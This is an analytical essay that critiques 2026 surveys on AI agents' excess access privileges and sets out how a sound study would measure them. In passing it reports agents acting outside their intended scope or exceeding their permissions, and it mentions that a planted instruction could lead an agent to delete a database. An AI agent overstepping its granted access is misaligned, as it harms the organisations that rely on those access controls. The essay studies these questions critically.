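Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for APIs and agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the answers in detail. Okta, which sells login and identity software, surveyed security chiefs for its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). Semperis' *The State of Identity Security in the AI Era* covers organisations in eight countries.

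Teleport, which sells a system that replaces passwords and static keys, commissioned the telephone interviews for *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (Teleport, 2026). The most recent results appear in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026). An executive from Illumio, which sells software that contains intruders within a network, interprets the findings there, so Illumio probably sponsored the survey.

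The table paraphrases the questions from the published results.

| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | Question | Result | Was "privileged" or "least privilege" defined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron, for Aembit | 228 IT and security professionals | Do agents often receive more access than their tasks need? | 74% agree | No published definition |
| EMA, for Cequence | 202 IT and security leaders | Are you confident your agents don't have more access than they need? | 94% very or somewhat confident | No published definition |
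| EMA, for Cequence | The same 202 | How do agents get their access? | 33% least privilege | Yes, briefly, as access scoped to the task |
| Okta | 306 security chiefs and executives | Can you identify all agents, control what they reach and authorise what they do? | 47%, 46% and 45% agree | The question uses neither term |
| Semperis | 1,100 organisations | Does your organisation register, authenticate and authorise AI identities? | 65% yes, 27% partially | The question uses neither term |
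| Teleport | 205 infrastructure security leaders | Do AI systems have more access than a person in the same role would get? | 51% slightly more, 19% significantly more | No; the person is the standard |
| Zorz, probably for Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Can you see and audit every action an agent takes? | 49% yes | The question uses neither term |

Nobody in these surveys examined an agent's permissions. The Okta, Semperis and October results in the table don't measure excess access, although people may cite them as evidence of it. Whether or not an organisation can audit its agents or registers every one, it may have given them very little access or made them all administrators.

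Some questions also assume part of their answer. Semperis asked what share of the workforce has AI on local machines "where it can access SSH and encryption keys". A respondent might answer 40% because that share of staff have AI programs, even if the programs cannot reach any keys. From the answers, Semperis reports that 92% of organisations have AI with access to keys on at least some machines. It also reports that 93% use or plan to use agents for tasks such as password resets, a figure that combines the 29% that already do with the 64% that intend to within a year.

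Teleport's comparison with people is hard to interpret for a different reason. An agent that does the work of three clerks may need more access than any one of them, while one with the same access as an administrator may have far too much, because the administrator may too. Teleport also describes the comparison as being with the access a person would get to accomplish the same task. This is a stricter standard than the access a person has in a role, which normally includes permissions for many tasks.

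Breakdowns by country call for particular caution because the groups are small. Okta reports that German security chiefs have the highest confidence in their oversight of agents, but only 8.5% of its survey respondents, or about 26 people, were in Germany. It also reports that only 12% of US security chiefs feel fully aligned with their boards on AI risk, which is about five people.

### How 94% and 33% can both be true

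Managers in the EMA survey appear to contradict themselves. Of 202 respondents, 190 were very or somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 66 reported giving agents least-privilege access. Of the 136 who did not choose least privilege, at most 12 did not express confidence, so at least 124 respondents (61% of the sample) gave conflicting answers.

But many of those people were only "somewhat" confident. Among the 98 who were "very confident", the same calculation shows only that at least 32 did not report least privilege, or 16% of the sample. According to TechInformed, the question about access concerned new agents. A manager might give new agents broad access, trim it after a month and be fairly confident in the result.

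Two other answers are harder to reconcile. TechInformed reports that 47% of respondents, or 95 people, had no automated, central inventory of their agents. At least 83 of them were still confident that their agents did not have too much access. Some may keep a list by hand, but the rest were confident about agents they had no list of.

Cequence Security describes its survey results more strongly than the answers support. *New Cequence & EMA Research* says that the two-thirds without least privilege all run on broad standing permissions. Only 46% of respondents chose an answer describing such permissions (38% with periodic reviews and 8% with few or no reviews). Another 11% give an agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and 9% have no consistent process. Cequence's security chief, Randolph Barr, told SecureWorld that 33% of agents have least privilege, but that figure is a share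 of respondents, and each company counts equally regardless of how many agents it has.

A figure on abandoned projects contains the same mistake. Cequence announced that 31% of agent pilots had been paused, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, respondents were asked what had happened to *most* of the pilots that did not reach production, and 31% of them gave one of those answers, so the survey doesn't show what share of pilots were abandoned.

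### Why the figures conflict

The EMA and Cloud Security Alliance results don't necessarily conflict, because the surveys asked about different agents. EMA found that 94% of respondents were confident that their own agents did not have too much access, while 74% of the Alliance's respondents thought that agents in general often do. The Alliance also asked respondents about their own agents, and 57% were at least moderately confident that these had clear identities and suitable access. So at least 31% of its respondents thought both that agents often get too much access and that their own were under reasonable control. Both views can be true, but some of these respondents are probably overrating their own companies' controls.

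The answer scale also affects the result. EMA's 94% combines "very" and "somewhat" confident. The Alliance's 57% leaves out the 19% who were "slightly" confident. Including them would make it 76%. The wording of the Alliance's statement may have mattered too, because survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown.

Surveys that use the same word may be about different things. The share of organisations with "visibility" varies enormously:

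- 95% believe they can track non-human identities, a category that includes ordinary programs, in Biometric Update's *Lack of visibility into AI agents and identities brings threats to orgs*.
- 90% of executives are confident in their visibility into AI tools, in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026).
- 84% claim visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, in the October survey.
- 47% of security chiefs are confident they can identify all their agents, in Okta's other survey.
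- 23% report full visibility into their agents, in ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps*.

In the same year, Okta published a figure of 90% from executives in several departments, who were thinking about AI tools, and one of 47% from people responsible for security. Rubrik sponsored the survey with the lowest figure, 23%, and considers even that probably too high.

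Figures on incidents vary for similar reasons. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 95% of companies linked an AI agent or other autonomous system to an insider incident in the past year. That total includes trivial incidents, and AI accounted for an average of 28% of incidents at the companies that had any. EMA found that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, but more than half of those cases were near misses that staff caught before they did material harm. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, only 8% said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. A single minor error, such as a calendar agent opening the wrong meeting, could put a company in the 95% and the 65% and keep it out of the 8%.

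The word "privileged" adds to the confusion, because many employers, as CyberArk's 2025 survey found, apply it only to people.

All these respondents were describing their own employers, and often their own work. A security chief may be reluctant to admit having no idea what the company's agents can do, because that means admitting to a failure. Others may exaggerate a problem because they want a larger budget. Many won't know the answer. A third of the Alliance's respondents, for example, were unsure how often their agents' credentials change.

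The sponsors sell remedies for the problems they find. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, found that agents lack identities of their own. Semperis, which restores directories after attacks, found that only 32% of organisations are very confident they could regain control of their directories if an agent exposed administrators' credentials. Teleport, which replaces static credentials, found more incidents at companies that rely on them. A sponsor can strongly influence the findings without inventing data, by choosing the questions and deciding which answers go in the headline.

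### The case for using the surveys anyway

Despite these faults, one pattern keeps recurring. People report high confidence or a formal policy, then describe practices that fall short of it.

| Survey | Confidence or policy | Stated practice |
|---|---|---|
| EMA, for Cequence | 94% confident agents don't have too much access | 33% give new agents least privilege |
| October survey | 84% claim visibility | 49% can see and audit every action |
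| Baron | 57% at least moderately confident in agents' identities and access | 22% apply their access rules to agents very consistently |

A survey by Delinea, a vendor of access management software, found much the same. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026) reports that 99.7% of IT and security leaders have a formal policy on what data agents may access, but only about 51% of organisations check access against policy in real time. These sponsors sell different products and surveyed different people, so bias in the questions alone is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time.

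Survey answers about practice also deserve more weight than answers about confidence. Managers have little reason to invent a weakness, so an admission that new agents get broad access is probably true. If respondents tend to overstate their security, the real share of EMA's respondents who fail to apply least privilege is probably higher than 67%.

A good objection to this argument is that the second question in each pair is usually much harder to answer "yes" to than the first. A company that can audit 98% of its agents' actions should answer "no" when asked about "every action", but it can still reasonably claim visibility. Vendors also have a reason to publish surveys that find a gap and leave the others unpublished. The size of the gap therefore means little, and subtracting 49 from 84 does not measure overconfidence.

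The surveys are good enough to show that many organisations lack basic controls over agents and that managers' assurances are weak evidence, but not to estimate what share of agents hold excess access or to track progress. In May 2025, 52% of companies said they could track and audit all the data their agents use or share, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents have access to key data across the enterprise* (2025). The 49% figure from October 2026 does not show that auditing had got slightly worse, because that question was about agents' actions rather than data.

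Even answers to similar questions can differ widely. Delinea's figure for real-time checks is 51%, while 34% of respondents in EMA's survey evaluate authorisation when an agent attempts an action. EMA had 202 respondents, so if the sample were random, its figure would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The rest of the difference must come from who answered and how they understood the question.

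### Does excess access cause incidents?

Teleport divided its respondents into organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed and those whose systems had appropriate access. In the first group, 76% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% in the second. Teleport (2026) claimed in its announcement of the results that over-privileged AI systems "drive" incident rates 4.5 times higher.

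The overall incident rate was 59%, which makes it possible to work out the size of the groups. If *x* is the over-privileged share, then

76*x* + 17(1 − *x*) = 59, so *x* ≈ 0.71

This is about 146 of the 205 organisations, which is close to the 70% who said their AI systems had more access than a person would, so Teleport may have used that answer to form the groups. If so, the study compared AI systems' access with people's access and did not establish what access the systems needed.

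About ten of the roughly 59 organisations in the second group reported an incident. With so few cases, the estimated ratio of 4.5 is imprecise, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 8. A difference this large is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

The incident rate also includes suspected incidents. Of all respondents, 35% had confirmed an incident and 24% only suspected one. Even if every suspected incident was in the over-privileged group and turned out to be false, that group's rate would be about 42%, still well above 17%. Access and incidents are therefore still linked, but the link might be much weaker than in the headline figure.

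The excess access may not have caused the incidents. An organisation usually investigates after an incident, and may only then discover that an agent had too much access. If it has had no incident, it may never have looked, so its manager reports that everything is in order. This explanation is difficult to rule out because the same person answered the questions about access and incidents at the same time.

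A third factor could also increase both excess access and incidents. Suppose 100 companies use AI heavily and 100 use it lightly, and that access has no effect at all on incidents:

| | Over-privileged | Not over-privileged | Incident rate in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 90 | 10 | 70% |
| Light users | 30 | 70 | 20% |

The over-privileged companies would have 63 + 6 = 69 incidents among 120, or 58%. The others would have 7 + 14 = 21 among 80, or 26%. An analyst who ignored how heavily each company used AI would see more than twice the incident rate at over-privileged companies, and might credit least privilege for the difference.

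Teleport's results suggest that something like this is happening. Incident rates ranged from 36% in media and entertainment to 84% in financial services, and Teleport suggests that the industries with high rates are further ahead in using AI. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest, but lowering their confidence would probably not prevent incidents. Teleport leaves the cause of that difference open, yet it treats the similar difference in incident rates associated with access as a reason to buy better controls.

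Teleport calls access the best predictor it found, ahead of industry and confidence, but its report compares one factor at a time. Separating the factors' effects would require comparing over-privileged and well-scoped organisations in the same industry with similar use of AI. The report covers only about 59 well-scoped organisations across seven industries, so some of those comparisons would involve a handful of companies.

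A single hidden factor could explain the whole difference only if it were at least 4.5 times as common among over-privileged organisations as among the others and raised the incident rate at least 4.5 times. Several weaker factors, together with incidents that changed how managers saw their agents' access, could explain it more easily.

There is also an argument, independent of the survey, that excess access causes harm. An agent that cannot delete a database will not do so by mistake or by following a planted instruction. Removing excess access therefore probably prevents some incidents, but this argument gives no reason to expect a reduction of three-quarters. Many of the incidents in the survey may not have involved agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, Teleport's definition of "AI in infrastructure" included tools for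 detecting incidents and for running operations through chat, as well as agents.

### What a sound study would measure

A study of over-privilege should sample agents rather than managers, because managers can only give opinions. The researchers would choose organisations at random from a business register, search each one for agents, and estimate how many they had missed. They would then draw a random sample from the agents they found, counting each configuration once. They should also report which organisations refused to take part, since those with the worst controls may be the most likely to refuse.

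It is better to study a few agents in many organisations than many agents in a few. Agents at one company tend to resemble each other because the same team set them up, so the twentieth adds less information than the first. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of agents by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number sampled at each organisation and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With *r* at 0.3, 1,000 agents from 50 organisations are worth about 150 independent ones, and a result near 50% would have a margin of error of eight points. If the same 1,000 came from 200 organisations, they would be worth about 455, and the margin would fall to under five points.

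The researchers would publish their definition of privileged access before collecting any data. They would then trace each agent's effective access and compare it with what its tasks required, using logs and trials with permissions removed. They would also report how often two people classified the same agent the same way.

The results should give the share of agents with any excess access, the share with excess *privileged* access, and how long they held it. If 80% of agents could read one folder too many and 5% could make themselves administrators, reporting only that "80% are over-privileged" would be accurate but would omit the more urgent problem of the 5%.

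Before examining the agents, the researchers could ask each organisation's managers the usual survey questions, then compare the answers with the measurements to see how far the surveys can be trusted. If agents in organisations with "very confident" managers had as much excess access as agents elsewhere, readers could ignore that question in future. If managers' admissions of broad access proved reliable, a cheap survey could replace some of the measurement.

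Testing whether excess access causes incidents requires following organisations over time. Researchers would first record each agent's access, then count incidents for a year, using written rules for what counts as an incident and how serious it is. A large company could run a better test by itself. If it had 40 teams, it could choose 20 at random and remove their agents' unneeded permissions in January, then do the same for the other 20 in July. If the first 20 teams had fewer incidents than the others between January and July, the removal would be the likely reason. The company should also count unfinished tasks, to see whether the removal kept agents from completing their work.
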